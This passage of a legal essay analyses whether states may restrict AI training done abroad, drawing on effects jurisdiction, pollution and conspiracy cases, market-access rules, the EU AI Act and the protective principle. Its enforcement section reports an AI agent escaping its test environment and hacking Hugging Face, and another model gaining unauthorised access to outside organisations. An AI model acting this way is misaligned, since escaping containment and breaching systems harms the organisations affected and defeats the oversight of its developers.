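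In *Empagran* (2004), buyers who had overpaid for vitamins outside the United States because of a worldwide cartel sued in American courts. The Supreme Court held that the 1982 statute did not cover their claims if their losses were independent of the harm to Americans. The Court was interpreting an American statute, but it chose this reading partly out of respect for other countries' authority over their own markets. By the same reasoning, State E can base jurisdiction only on the danger to people in State E, even if the accident could kill people everywhere.

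The EU's top court took longer to accept the principle. In the 1988 wood pulp case, it relied instead on foreign producers having carried out their agreement inside the European market. Li dates the court's formal acceptance of the principle to *Intel* (2017). Intel had paid the computer maker Lenovo to delay or cancel laptops that used a rival's chips. The court asked whether this conduct would foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU, and held that probable effects were enough to meet the foreseeability requirement.

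China, Japan and Germany have also written the effects principle into their competition laws, and Li concludes that it is most likely part of customary law in that field. Its status in other fields is less certain. Van Benthem and colleagues warn that nobody has settled how large an effect must be to justify jurisdiction, which leaves states a lot of discretion online, where almost anything can be said to affect almost anything else.

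### The smelter at Trail

Pollution is physically a closer comparison than a cartel, because a factory can harm people across a border without anyone intending it. The lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, is about ten miles from the United States and has caused two well-known disputes.

*Trail Smelter* concerned sulphur dioxide that drifted from a Canadian smelter into Washington State and damaged crops and trees. The United States agreed with Canada to arbitrate rather than apply its own law to the smelter. The tribunal awarded damages in 1938 and set limits on the smelter's emissions in 1941. The case is the classic authority for a host state's duty to prevent serious harm across its borders, but it gives little guidance on whether the neighbouring state may regulate the plant. The emission limits did protect against future harm, but both governments had consented to the tribunal's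 authority, and the United States had already proved actual damage.

The second dispute was about slag, a waste containing arsenic, lead and mercury. Until 1995 the smelter dumped up to 145,000 tons of it a year into the Columbia River, which carried it into Washington. In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency ordered the smelter's owner, Teck Cominco, to study the contamination. The company did not comply, and two members of the Colville tribes sued to enforce the order.

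The district court assumed it was applying American law abroad, and allowed this because the harm was in the United States. Judge Ronald Gould (2006) reached the same result for the Ninth Circuit in *Pakootas v. Teck Cominco Metals, Ltd* without relying on effects. The statute imposes liability for an actual or threatened "release" of hazardous substances, and metals were leaching from slag that already lay in the United States. Gould therefore treated the case as a domestic application of the statute. Li finds the reasoning convoluted, but it has the advantage of avoiding a claim over the smelter.

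The slag had crossed the border before it threatened anyone in Washington, so the word "threatened" helps State E less than it seems to. A copy of the weights on a server in State E would be comparable to that slag, but weights still in State C are more like slag still in Canada.

Gould also pointed out that the American statute did not require Teck to stop dumping slag, which was a matter for Canadian law. State E could take the same approach and make foreign developers pay for any damage their models cause there. Such a law would be fairly easy to defend. It can also work in practice. ELR's *Pakootas v. Teck Cominco Metals, Ltd* (2018) reports that the Ninth Circuit later upheld Teck's liability for a tribe's costs. But a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets, and compensation can't help people who have died. State E wants to prevent the accident, so it needs jurisdiction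 before any damage occurs.

### The argument for AI training

The case for State E's jurisdiction has four premises:

1. A risk of harm in State E is an effect in State E.
2. The effect is substantial.
3. It is foreseeable.
4. It is direct, or "immediate" in the European version.

If all four are true, State E may forbid the training under the effects principle, at least if that principle extends beyond economic law.

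The first premise is the most doubtful. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* covered conduct that "has or is intended to have substantial effect" within a state's territory. The 2018 version, which H2O's *Territorial Principle* reproduces, refers only to conduct that "has a substantial effect". This change may not matter much, since van Benthem and colleagues note that some states still claim jurisdiction over intended effects that never happen. But an intended effect is different from a risk that the developer would like to avoid.

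### Conspiracies stopped in time

Criminal courts sometimes act before anyone has suffered harm. In *Somchai Liangsiriprasert v. The Government of the United States of America* (1990), American officials wanted Hong Kong to extradite a Thai man for conspiring to send heroin to the United States. The Privy Council, then Hong Kong's highest court of appeal, had to decide whether Hong Kong could have tried a similar plot aimed at its own territory. It held that Hong Kong could try people for a conspiracy made abroad to traffic drugs in Hong Kong, even if they had not yet done anything there to carry it out.

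The English courts adopted this rule in *Regina v Sansom* the following year and applied it again in *R v Jamshid Hashemi Naini* (1999). The United Nations survey also mentions American statutes that cover people who merely conspire abroad to import drugs. This approach is sensible, because otherwise a court could not act until the drugs had arrived. State E can similarly argue that it should not have to wait for the deaths before it acts.

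However, all these cases rest on intent. The smugglers planned to commit a crime in a particular place and would have succeeded if nobody had stopped them. The AI company plans to sell a useful product, and an accident in State E would be a failure of that plan. An engineer who trained a model to attack State E would be in the smugglers' position, but a halt law mostly covers people who mean no harm.

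State E might reply that intent can be objective, so that a company intends any effect that was reasonably foreseeable. Li notes that antitrust lawyers disagree about whether foreseeability is enough or the company must want the effect. If it is enough, a developer whose own safety report describes the accident could meet that test. But then intent adds nothing to the third premise, and the conspiracy cases no longer support State E, because the defendants in those cases wanted the result.

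### Mergers blocked in advance

Merger control supports the first premise better, because it deals with predicted harm and does not require bad intent. In 1996 the European Commission blocked a merger between the platinum businesses of a South African and a British company. The mines were in South Africa, whose competition authority had not objected. An EU court upheld the decision in 1999, in *Gencor*, because the merger would foreseeably have had an immediate and substantial effect in Europe. The court counted the creation of a market in which later abuses would make economic sense as an immediate effect, even though no abuse had yet occurred. Li cites a similar Chinese decision from 2014, which prohibited the shipping lines Maersk, MSC and CMA CGM from setting up a joint network centre.

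A supporter of State E could say that training a dangerous model creates the conditions for a disaster in much the same way. The platinum merger is probably the best precedent for treating a risk as an effect. But the Commission predicted that the merger would probably damage competition, whereas a dangerous training run is unlikely to cause any damage. The platinum companies also sold to European customers, so the merger would have changed a market where they already operated.

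The larger objection is that this argument would give every country jurisdiction over every large training run. Lawyers have already faced this problem with climate change. In a 2011 opinion about airline emissions, Advocate General Kokott, an adviser to the EU's top court, wrote that greenhouse gases can affect every state wherever they are emitted. Li doubts that each ton of carbon dioxide causes direct, substantial and foreseeable harm everywhere else, and that every state should be able to regulate every emitter. Van Benthem and colleagues report a similar worry that a loose effects principle could become universal jurisdiction.

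Only a few companies can carry out the largest AI training runs, while billions of people emit carbon dioxide. This helps State E, because it is much easier to connect a particular AI risk to a particular developer than to connect climate harm to a particular emitter. But nearly 200 governments could still have a claim over that developer, and they might make inconsistent demands.

State E could try to avoid relying on the effects principle by making it a crime to expose people in State E to a serious danger of death. An element of the offence, the exposure, would then arguably occur in its territory. Many countries have similar endangerment offences for domestic conduct, such as dangerous driving. But if a state could create a territorial link just by naming the risk in its criminal code, the distinction between territorial and effects jurisdiction would disappear. A badly maintained dam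 similarly endangers people downstream in another country, and countries usually deal with that through treaties and complaints to the upstream government rather than by prosecuting the operator before the dam fails.

### An expected 50,000 deaths

Suppose State E has 50 million people and the training run has a 0.1% chance of leading to an accident that kills all of them.

0.001 × 50,000,000 = 50,000 expected deaths

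If a project has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone in a population of 50 million, the expected loss is 50,000 lives, even though there is a 99.9% chance that nobody dies. It would be strange to call that effect insubstantial when the US Supreme Court in *Hartford Fire* found that limits on the kinds of insurance businesses could buy had a substantial effect. Even if the probability were a hundred times lower, the expected loss would be 500 lives.

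Courts sometimes multiply a probability by a loss to decide whether somebody was careless, usually after an accident, but this calculation does not determine which country's law applies. In *Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge, Hand suggested that an owner is careless not to take a precaution that would cost less than the probability of an accident times the damage. If State E values a life at $5 million, the expected loss from the run is $250 billion, so almost any precaution would be worthwhile under Hand's formula.

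Foreseeability is harder to show. *Intel* accepted probable effects as enough, but this accident is not probable, even though people can describe it in advance. State E could look to negligence law, which is sometimes more generous. In 1966 the Privy Council held a ship's operators liable for a fire in Sydney Harbour after an oil spill, even though the risk of fire had seemed very small, because the risk would have been easy to avoid. The decision shows that an unlikely harm can be foreseeable, but it concerned a fire that had already happened.

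The 0.1% estimate cannot be based on an accident rate, because no AI accident has ever killed a country's entire population. If one expert thinks the risk is a hundred times higher and another thinks it is a hundred times lower, their estimates of expected deaths are 5 million and 500. State E's case would be much stronger if tests on an earlier version had shown a specific dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen. It would be weaker if rivals were about to train similar models, since stopping this run would then remove only part of the risk.

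### Internal use, release and theft

American courts disagree about what "direct" means in the 1982 statute. The Ninth Circuit held in 2004 that the effect must follow as an immediate consequence. The case concerned an agreement that kept a rival out of the tomato seed market, and the court thought the loss of tomatoes nobody had yet developed was too uncertain to be direct. In 2012 the Seventh Circuit required only a reasonably close causal link. State E would almost certainly fail the Ninth Circuit's test and might also fail the Seventh Circuit's.

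The 0.1% could easily consist of several uncertain steps. Perhaps there is a 10% chance that the model can cause a disaster, a 10% chance that somebody then steals it, and a 10% chance that the thief uses it successfully. These invented figures multiply to 0.1%, but the second and third steps are other people's decisions. The strength of the causal link depends on how the model gets from the training run to the accident:

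| Path | What happens after training | How direct is the link? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer runs the model for its own work and loses control of it | Fairly direct, since no outsider has to do anything |
| Release through a paid service | A customer misuses the model, or it fails in the customer's hands | Weaker, though the developer can still watch for misuse and cut off access |
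| Release of the weights | Anyone may copy and alter the model | Weaker, since the developer no longer controls who uses it |
| Theft | A criminal gets past the developer's security and uses the model | Weakest, since the thief acts against the developer's wishes |

State E's argument for directness is therefore strongest when the company uses the model internally. The company both trains and runs the model, so State E doesn't have to attribute a stranger's choices to it. But the accident must also be foreseeable, and a court may find it easier to imagine a criminal misusing a model than a model escaping its developer's control. Better evidence about how the model behaves could change that.

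When a customer deliberately misuses a released model, courts often treat the customer's choice as breaking the chain of causation. They are less likely to do so if the misuse was exactly what the developer should have guarded against. Likewise, a developer that leaves dangerous weights poorly protected can't easily blame a thief for everything, just as a company couldn't if it left explosives in an unlocked shed. State E would have a much simpler case against the thief, who may intend the harm and so be in the same position as the smugglers in *Liangsiriprasert*.

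For a halt law, stopping the training is the safest choice because it prevents all four paths at once. But training is also the step furthest from the harm, so State E would have a better legal claim if it waited and prohibited a dangerous use or release instead. By then the weights would exist, and someone might already have copied them.

### Passive personality

Passive personality, which is jurisdiction based on the victim's nationality, does not solve the problem of harm that has not yet happened. In 1886 Mexico arrested an American named Cutting for libelling a Mexican citizen in a Texas newspaper, and the United States protested. States now widely accept this ground in terrorism cases, where attackers often choose victims for their nationality. The usual objection, that an offender can't know which country's citizens he will harm, is weaker for a model that could kill people everywhere,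 since the developer can expect victims of every nationality.

But passive personality requires a victim, and before an accident there isn't one. If State E could count citizens at risk as victims, it could include those who live abroad. If 2 million of them faced the same 0.1% risk, that would add 2,000 expected deaths, but the link to the training would be no more direct. Some countries, including Germany, also limit this ground to conduct that is a crime where it takes place. Under such a rule, State E could not apply its halt law to training that State C allows. It might still be able to prosecute the developer for negligent killing if the accident killed its citizens abroad.

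## Market access as indirect regulation of training abroad

Unlike State E, State D has customers the developer wants. State D can bar anyone from selling the finished model there unless its training met State D's standards, so it doesn't have to forbid the training in State C. This is a market-access condition, a rule that a product must satisfy before anyone may sell or use it in a state, wherever it comes from.

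Most of these conditions concern the product itself. If State D bans lead paint on toys, an inspector can test the toy without knowing anything about the factory. Other conditions concern how the producer worked. Since 1989 the United States has banned imports of shrimp caught with nets that drown sea turtles, although inspecting the shrimp can't show which net was used. Four Asian countries complained to the World Trade Organization, whose appeal body ruled in 1998 that the United States had applied the ban unfairly. The appeal body did not reject conditions on fishing methods in principle, and it accepted a revised version of the ban in 2001. It noted that the turtles migrate through American waters, but left open whether a state needs such a link to impose this kind of condition. A limit on the size of a training run is much more like the turtle rule than the paint rule, because it concerns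 how a model was made.

Many lawyers call such conditions territorial because the state regulates only sales within its territory. The foreign producer has no duty until it decides to sell there, and it can escape the duty by leaving. The law professor Joanne Scott uses a more exact term, "territorial extension", for EU laws that apply only when something happens in EU territory but then take account of conduct elsewhere. The producer's choice is less free when the market is larger. A company that earns half its money in State D can hardly leave, and Krisch worries about this kind of power.

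### The airline emissions case

From January 2012 the EU required airlines to hand over emission allowances, which are tradable permits to emit carbon dioxide, for every flight that landed at or left an EU airport. The allowances had to cover the whole flight, so an American airline flying from San Francisco to London needed them for fuel burned over the United States, Canada and the Atlantic. American airlines and their trade association challenged the scheme in an English court, which referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

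The Court of Justice of the European Union (2011) upheld the scheme in case C-366/10. It reasoned that an aircraft at an EU airport is on EU territory, and so under the EU's "unlimited jurisdiction", and that it is there because the airline chose to fly that route. The EU may require operators to meet its environmental criteria as a condition of doing business on its territory, and those criteria may take the whole flight into account. The court added that pollution originating partly outside the EU can still affect its air, sea or land.

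The airlines objected that, under a treaty with the United States, EU law applied to their aircraft only when they entered, left or were inside EU territory, whereas the scheme also covered the parts of the flight over the high seas and other countries. The Court answered that the scheme applies only to operators that use EU airports, not to aircraft that merely fly over those places. This explains which operators have to pay, but it doesn't fully answer their objection to paying for the parts of the flight outside EU territory. Kokott (2011) gave a better answer in *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott*, which was that the scheme gives airlines a reason to burn less fuel over Canada but sets no speed or fuel limit there.

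The judgment is good authority for market-access conditions within the EU but weaker elsewhere, because an EU court was reviewing an EU law and checked its compliance with customary international law only for "manifest errors". The resistance that Krisch describes continued after the ruling, and the EU soon suspended the scheme for flights to and from other continents.

A halt law is also stricter than the airline scheme. The Court pointed out that the scheme did not cap an airline's emissions, so a company could fly as much as it liked if it bought enough allowances. A developer could not buy allowances to exceed State D's training level. It could still train the model above that level and sell it elsewhere, though, so State D would not be giving orders in State C.

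### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is the most developed law of this type for AI. Under Article 2, it applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, regardless of where the provider is based or where the model was trained. "Placing on the market" means supplying the model in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. An American company with no servers or employees in Europe can do that by offering customers in France access over the internet. Before doing so, it must appoint a representative in the EU whom officials can contact.

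The heavier duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations. Several duties concern the training in some way:

| Duty | What the provider must do | Link to the training |
|---|---|---|
| Notification (Article 52) | Tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations | Can fall due before the run ends |
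| Documentation (Article 53) | Record how it trained and tested the model | Describes the run |
| Copyright policy (Article 53) | Comply with EU copyright law, including authors' opt-outs | Limits which data it may use |
| Public summary (Article 53) | Describe the training content | Describes the data |
| Risk assessment (Article 55) | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Includes risks from development |
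| Security (Article 55) | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure | Arguably covers weights before release |

Of the duties in the EU AI Act, the copyright duty comes closest to regulating how a developer trains a model, and none limits the size of a training run. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but these powers concern the EU market, so a company that withdraws its model there can still use it in California.

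Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. This exclusion is in tension with a duty to give notice during training and to assess the risks of development. For a company's first model, the Commission would probably struggle to enforce much before the first sale. Enforcement is easier against a company that already sells older models in Europe, because it could lose those sales.

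### The dispute over recital 106

Recital 106, part of the preamble explaining the law's purpose, extends the copyright duty to every provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the copying for training took place. The stated aim is fair competition, which is also the main argument for the House of Lords' clause.

*Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025), a policy brief for a project that Meta and Google helped to fund, tests this on an example from the law professor Alexander Peukert. A company trains its model in Japan, where the law on copying for AI training is more permissive, and then offers it in Europe. A European author who had opted out of such copying sues. Even if a European court accepts the case, it has to apply Japanese copyright law to copying in Japan, so the author probably loses. Under Recital 106 of the AI Act, however, the company should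 still have respected the opt-out.

Defenders of the recital call it a "market entry requirement" that follows from Article 2. Quintais replies that a recital cannot create a duty. Article 53 requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and that law does not govern copying in Japan, so he thinks the recital adds a rule that is not in the article. EU copyright law also treats copying and sale as separate acts, so he rejects the argument that they form one process because the product could not exist without the copying. A proposed compromise would apply the duty only when a developer copied websites from servers in the EU. Quintais finds this impractical because many websites keep copies on servers around the world. Getty had a similar difficulty in proving where training happened.

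He seems right that a recital is a poor place for such a rule. But he accepts that a provider who ignores recital 106 could be fined under the AI Act without having infringed any copyright. The EU could therefore meet his main objection by moving the rule into Article 53. The provider would still be fined for conduct that was lawful where it happened, but the airline judgment allows that. State D can avoid this dispute by writing its training condition into the operative part of its law and not borrowing the standard from a field as territorial as copyright.

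### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Next Web adds that a company can be fined just for refusing to provide information. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that amendments adopted in July delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 at the earliest, but the powers over general-purpose models began on schedule.

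The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler, whose firm represents foreign providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

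The hardest cases so far concern two American companies. In the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. According to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Some lawyers say the research exemption excludes them.

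The Commission has spoken more firmly than it has acted. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. In November it was still asking the two companies how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter that urged EU leaders to ensure full enforcement, including evaluations, removal from the market and fines. The signatories worry that the strictest duties depend on providers' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by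 2030.

### Do foreign companies comply or stay away?

The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for companies following EU rules worldwide because one version of a product is cheaper than two. The AI Act may be having some of this effect. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) reports research finding that nearly half of the companies that cited the Act in their governance disclosures had no legal duty to follow it. This is fairly weak evidence, because a company can mention a law in a governance document without changing how it trains its models.

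Some companies have held products back instead. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulation there was unpredictable. Apple delayed its AI features for European iPhones until spring 2025. Their complaints were mainly about data protection and competition law, so these cases are weak evidence of how companies will respond to the AI Act. Meta's decision still shows how a law meant to halt training could fail, because the company trained the models anyway and released them elsewhere under a licence that excluded companies based in the EU.

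The Brussels effect should be strongest where a company can't easily make two versions of a product. A single training run can't be above the regulatory threshold for one country and below it for another, but a developer can train two models and could sell the large one in most of the world and a smaller one in State D.

### A sales condition for State D

Suppose State D bans the supply of any model whose training exceeded the stated level. A developer might train a large model in State C, distil it into a small one, and sell only the small model in State D. The small model's own training would be well below the level, although the model would not exist without the large one. To prevent this, State D would have to extend the ban to models derived from a banned model.

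A developer could also stay below the training threshold and use more computing power when the model answers questions. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in one design might take only 10^24 in another that reasons for longer or tries many answers. Existing thresholds do not account for this.

State D could close most of these gaps by banning every product of a company that has exceeded the level anywhere. This would give it far more leverage but weaken its territorial argument. Banning a spreadsheet assistant because its maker trained an unrelated model in State C looks less like a product rule than like the contested American sanctions on foreigners who trade with third countries.

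State D can prove the size of a training run more easily than most of the other states can. It can require the developer to document the size with chip records and cloud bills, and refuse market access if the records are missing. It cannot send inspectors to State C to check them. State D should also apply the rule equally to its own companies, since a condition that applies only to foreign companies is likely to break its trade commitments.

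### A model that nobody sells

The developer may not sell the model. It could keep the weights in State C and use the model to trade shares, design drugs or help build its successor. The sales condition would then never apply, because nobody would supply the model in State D.

The EU's text leaves a similar gap. Recital 97 says that the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Some scholars take this to cover internal use of the most powerful models. However, the recital also excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market, and a recital cannot widen Article 2. A developer outside the EU that has never offered its model there would have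 a good argument that the Act does not apply.

Article 2 also covers foreign companies when people in the EU use the output of their AI systems. State D could adopt the same rule. If the developer used its model to design a drug and sold the drug in State D, the model could then fall under State D's law. But this rule would not cover a model that the developer uses only for its own research.

This gap matters because a model can cause harm before anyone buys it. The agent that broke into Hugging Face was in testing at the time. Someone could also steal weights the developer never meant to release. State D would then have no sale to forbid, and would have only the same arguments about effects as State E.

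### When the prospect of lost sales deters

A supporter of market access could reply that developers plan ahead. Large training runs are expensive, so a company that expects to lose State D's customers may not start one. State D's rule could then prevent the training even though it applies only to sales.

An example shows how large State D's market would have to be. Suppose the large model would earn $10 billion in profit worldwide, 15% of it in State D, while a smaller model that meets the condition would earn $6 billion.

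$10 billion × (1 − 0.15) = $8.5 billion

The company earns more by training the large model and leaving State D. Complying would be more profitable only if State D provided more than 40% of the profit. Very few countries provide that much of a frontier developer's profit, but a group of countries with the same rule could. If the group provided half of the profit, the large model would earn only $5 billion.

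The threat of exclusion from State D's market should work best on companies that borrow heavily to build models for paying customers. Their lenders may refuse to fund a training run if the model will be barred from a large market, even before the company has earned anything there. The threat should have much less effect on a developer that gives its weights away, because it has few sales in State D to lose. A company that wants the model for its own research would care only if State D also banned its other products. A military laboratory with a government budget would have no reason to care, and the AI Act exempts systems intended exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

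Even a commercial developer will be deterred only if it believes that State D will refuse the model market access. Once the model exists, refusing access does not undo the training, and State D's own businesses will complain that their foreign competitors have a better tool. A developer that expects State D to give in may train the model anyway. The threat is more credible if State D passes the law before the training run starts and gives ministers no power to grant exceptions.

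## Whether catastrophic risk could justify protective jurisdiction

Under the protective principle, State E would not have to show an effect on its territory. A foreigner who forges State E's banknotes commits the offence when he prints them, even if the police in his own country seize them immediately. If a dangerous training run falls under the same principle, State E can forbid it before any accident. State A could also use the principle against the 180 foreigners on the developer's staff, whom its nationality clause does not cover.

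### Spies and forgers

Harvard Research's *Jurisdiction with Respect to Crime* (1935), the draft convention behind the modern list of grounds for jurisdiction, divides the protective principle into two articles. Article 7 covers crimes that foreigners commit abroad against a state's "security, territorial integrity or political independence", and espionage is the standard example. Article 8 covers forgery of a state's money, seals, stamps, passports and public documents.

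The drafters thought states needed protective jurisdiction because most countries did little to punish plots on their soil against other countries. A spy may break no law in the country where he works, and its government may be paying him. The drafters found protective laws in almost every country except Britain and the United States. French judges had justified their country's law in 1923 as a form of self-defence.

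A foreigner therefore can't defend himself by showing that his act was legal where he did it. Harvard Research proposed one exception, for acts done in exercise of a liberty that local law guarantees, such as free speech. The drafters admitted that this exception was a compromise to reassure the British and Americans and did not describe existing practice.

The exception would give State C a way to protect the developer. A law that guaranteed a right to carry out large training runs might be enough, but failing to ban them would not. Some legislatures have begun to write such laws. Montana's Right to Compute Act, passed in 2025, requires a compelling reason for state restrictions on the private use of computers.

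Section 412 of the Restatement (Fourth), which H2O's *Protective Principle* reproduces, contains the modern American wording of the principle. It covers foreigners' conduct abroad that is "directed against" the state's security or a few other fundamental interests. Its examples include espionage, counterfeiting, certain acts of terrorism, the murder of officials, lying under oath to a consul, and conspiracies to break immigration or customs laws. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) likewise describes a limited class of offences.

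### From drug boats to a warrant in Los Angeles

The class of offenses covered by protective jurisdiction has not stayed very limited. Resar traces what she calls "jurisdiction creep", in which governments broaden what counts as an essential interest and extend their criminal law to match. In 1890 a German court convicted a Frenchman of sedition for shouting "Vive la France" in France, partly because people in Germany could hear him. In 1919 a French military court sentenced a Spanish sea captain to 20 years for corresponding from Spain with subjects of an enemy country. The Harvard drafters thought that kind of prosecution went beyond what international law allowed.

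American courts later used the principle against drug smugglers. In 1985 a federal appeals court relied on it to uphold a law against possessing marijuana on ships in American "customs waters", and in 1993 another applied it to trafficking on the high seas. In 2008 two appeals judges wrote that Congress could punish crimes on the high seas whether or not the ship was otherwise subject to American jurisdiction. These cases help State E a little, because smugglers want money and don't set out to harm the United States. But smugglers knowingly commit a crime that nearly every country punishes, and the high seas belong to no state, whereas a developer in State C is doing something legal on that state's territory.

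The most disputed recent example is Hong Kong's National Security Law of 2020, which punishes secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces with sentences of up to life in prison. Article 38 applies the law to offences committed against Hong Kong from outside the region by people who are not permanent residents. In July 2020 Samuel Chu, an American citizen who campaigned in the United States for democracy in Hong Kong, learned that the Hong Kong authorities had issued a warrant for his arrest. He had not been to Hong Kong since 2019.

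Chinese and Hong Kong officials defend Article 38 under the protective principle. They correctly note that the principle does not require the act to be a crime where it happens. Under the Harvard draft, however, Chu would have a complete defence if the American constitution protects his campaigning as speech. Resar doubts that any of the draft's drafters would have accepted the Hong Kong law.

Article 38 is an awkward precedent for supporters of a halt law. If they argue that each government may decide for itself what threatens its survival, they are making the same argument Hong Kong uses against Chu. State E therefore needs a version of the protective principle that covers a dangerous training run but not a campaigner in California.

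### The argument for AI training

Such a version would need five premises:

1. Survival is a fundamental interest of every state.
2. The training threatens that interest.
3. Reckless danger is enough, even without a hostile aim.
4. The threat is credible enough for other states to accept the claim.
5. The law is fitted to the threat.

Few would dispute that survival is a fundamental interest. In 1883 the Institute of International Law, a private body of scholars, recognised a state's right to punish foreigners for acts abroad that attack its "social existence" and compromise its security. A law meant to keep a population alive would also avoid the objection in the *Sensor* case that the embargo served only a foreign policy aim.

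Whether an AI accident threatens the state itself depends on the accident's size. If one killed all 50 million people in State E, the state would be gone too. If one killed 200 people, states would normally treat it as a matter of public safety. If every threat to public safety counted as a threat to the state, State E could use the protective principle to regulate foreign car factories.

The second premise is harder to defend because a training run is not an attack. The weights it produces may be dangerous, but they cause harm only if somebody uses them, steals them or loses control of them. Supporters could answer that protective laws often cover preparation. The 1929 convention against counterfeiting requires its members to punish people who fraudulently make or obtain tools "peculiarly adapted" for forging money. But a frontier model has many lawful uses, unlike a forger's printing plate.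 The comparison is much stronger if tests on an earlier version have shown that the model can do something catastrophic.

A supporter could also point out that some of the accepted offences are minor. If State E may prosecute a foreigner for lying to its consul about a visa, it seems absurd that it can't prosecute one who knowingly puts its whole population at risk. The comparison is fair, but the harms differ in certainty as well as size. The lie has already interfered with State E's government by the time the consul records it, while the training run will probably never do so.

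### What "directed against" means

Most of the difficulty lies in the third premise. Both Restatements require conduct "directed against" the state, and an AI company that wants to sell a useful product does not seem to be directing anything against State E. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* words the effects principle differently, to cover conduct that "has or is intended to have" a substantial effect. This difference suggests that the drafters did not intend consequences alone to satisfy the protective principle.

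State E's best answer is counterfeiting, which is an accepted ground for protective jurisdiction even though most forgers want to get rich rather than harm the state whose money they copy. Lying to consuls is another accepted ground, and people who do it usually just want a visa. The accepted cases therefore can't require a hostile motive.

The offences traditionally covered by protective jurisdiction seem to require a target. A forger has to choose whose banknotes to copy, and a spy has to choose whose secrets to steal. A developer who trains a dangerous model has not chosen State E in this sense. If the training run would endanger State E, it would probably endanger State D and everybody else just as much.

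The developer may still be reckless, which means knowingly taking a serious risk without good reason. Suppose it estimates in its own safety report that the model has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone in State E, and the managers go ahead anyway. Many legal systems treat recklessness as nearly as blameworthy as intent. Supporters could add that a rule has the wrong priorities if it covers a man who wants to kill one minister but not a company that knowingly risks killing everyone in the state.

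That is a strong moral argument about blame, but requiring a target also lets a foreigner know whose law he has to obey. Someone who forges French passports can expect France to prosecute him and can look up French law. A developer whose model endangers everyone would have to follow the criminal law of nearly 200 states, which is the situation Brierly called intolerable after the *Lotus* judgment.

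Older laws were sometimes broader. Colombia's penal code of 1890, which Harvard Research quotes, punished foreigners abroad for acts or omissions that "compromise" the country's peace or security, wording that could easily cover reckless conduct. But Harvard Research catalogued such codes to find limits that everyone could accept. State E can say that the law has never clearly excluded recklessness, but to show that recklessness is covered, it needs cases in which states accepted jurisdiction over foreigners who were dangerous but not hostile, and the best ones concern oil tankers.

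### Canada's Arctic waters

In 1969 the American tanker Manhattan broke through the ice of the Northwest Passage to test a route for Alaskan oil. Canada feared that a spill in such cold water would do irreparable damage. In 1970 it passed the Arctic Waters Pollution Prevention Act, which claimed jurisdiction over shipping up to 100 nautical miles from its Arctic coast. The act let Canada set standards for a ship's hull, equipment and crew, and keep out ships that did not meet them. Most of this zone was high seas, where a ship normally answers only to the state whose flag it flies.

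The United States protested that international law gave Canada no basis for the Act, and worried that other countries would copy the claim for their own purposes. Canada replied that a danger to a state's environment is a threat to its security, which is very close to the protective principle. Canada also changed the terms on which it accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction so that no other state could challenge the Act there, which suggests that it was unsure of its case.

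Within 12 years, other states had largely accepted the Canadian position. Canada, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated what became Article 234 of the 1982 law of the sea convention. It lets coastal states make and enforce rules against pollution from ships in ice-covered areas within 200 nautical miles of their coasts. The rules must not discriminate between countries and must rest on the best available scientific evidence.

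This is probably the most encouraging precedent for State E. Canada regulated how foreigners built their ships as well as how they sailed them, even though no shipowner meant to pollute the Arctic and no spill had happened. Canada acted alone and its closest ally called its claim unlawful, but much of the claim became treaty law.

But Canada regulated ships that came to its coast, not what American shipyards could build, and an owner could avoid the Act by sending the ship elsewhere. The developer in State C can't avoid State E's rules this way, because it never goes near State E. Article 234 also gives State E only mixed support. States apparently thought that coastal states needed a special rule for icy seas, which suggests that the general law of protection did not already give them the power.

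### The wreck of the Torrey Canyon

On 18 March 1967 the Torrey Canyon, a Liberian-registered tanker carrying about 119,000 tons of crude oil, ran onto a reef outside British territorial waters, between Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly. Salvage crews failed to pull the ship free, it broke up, and oil reached the beaches. Ten days after the wreck, British aircraft began bombing it to burn the remaining oil, and Liberia did not protest.

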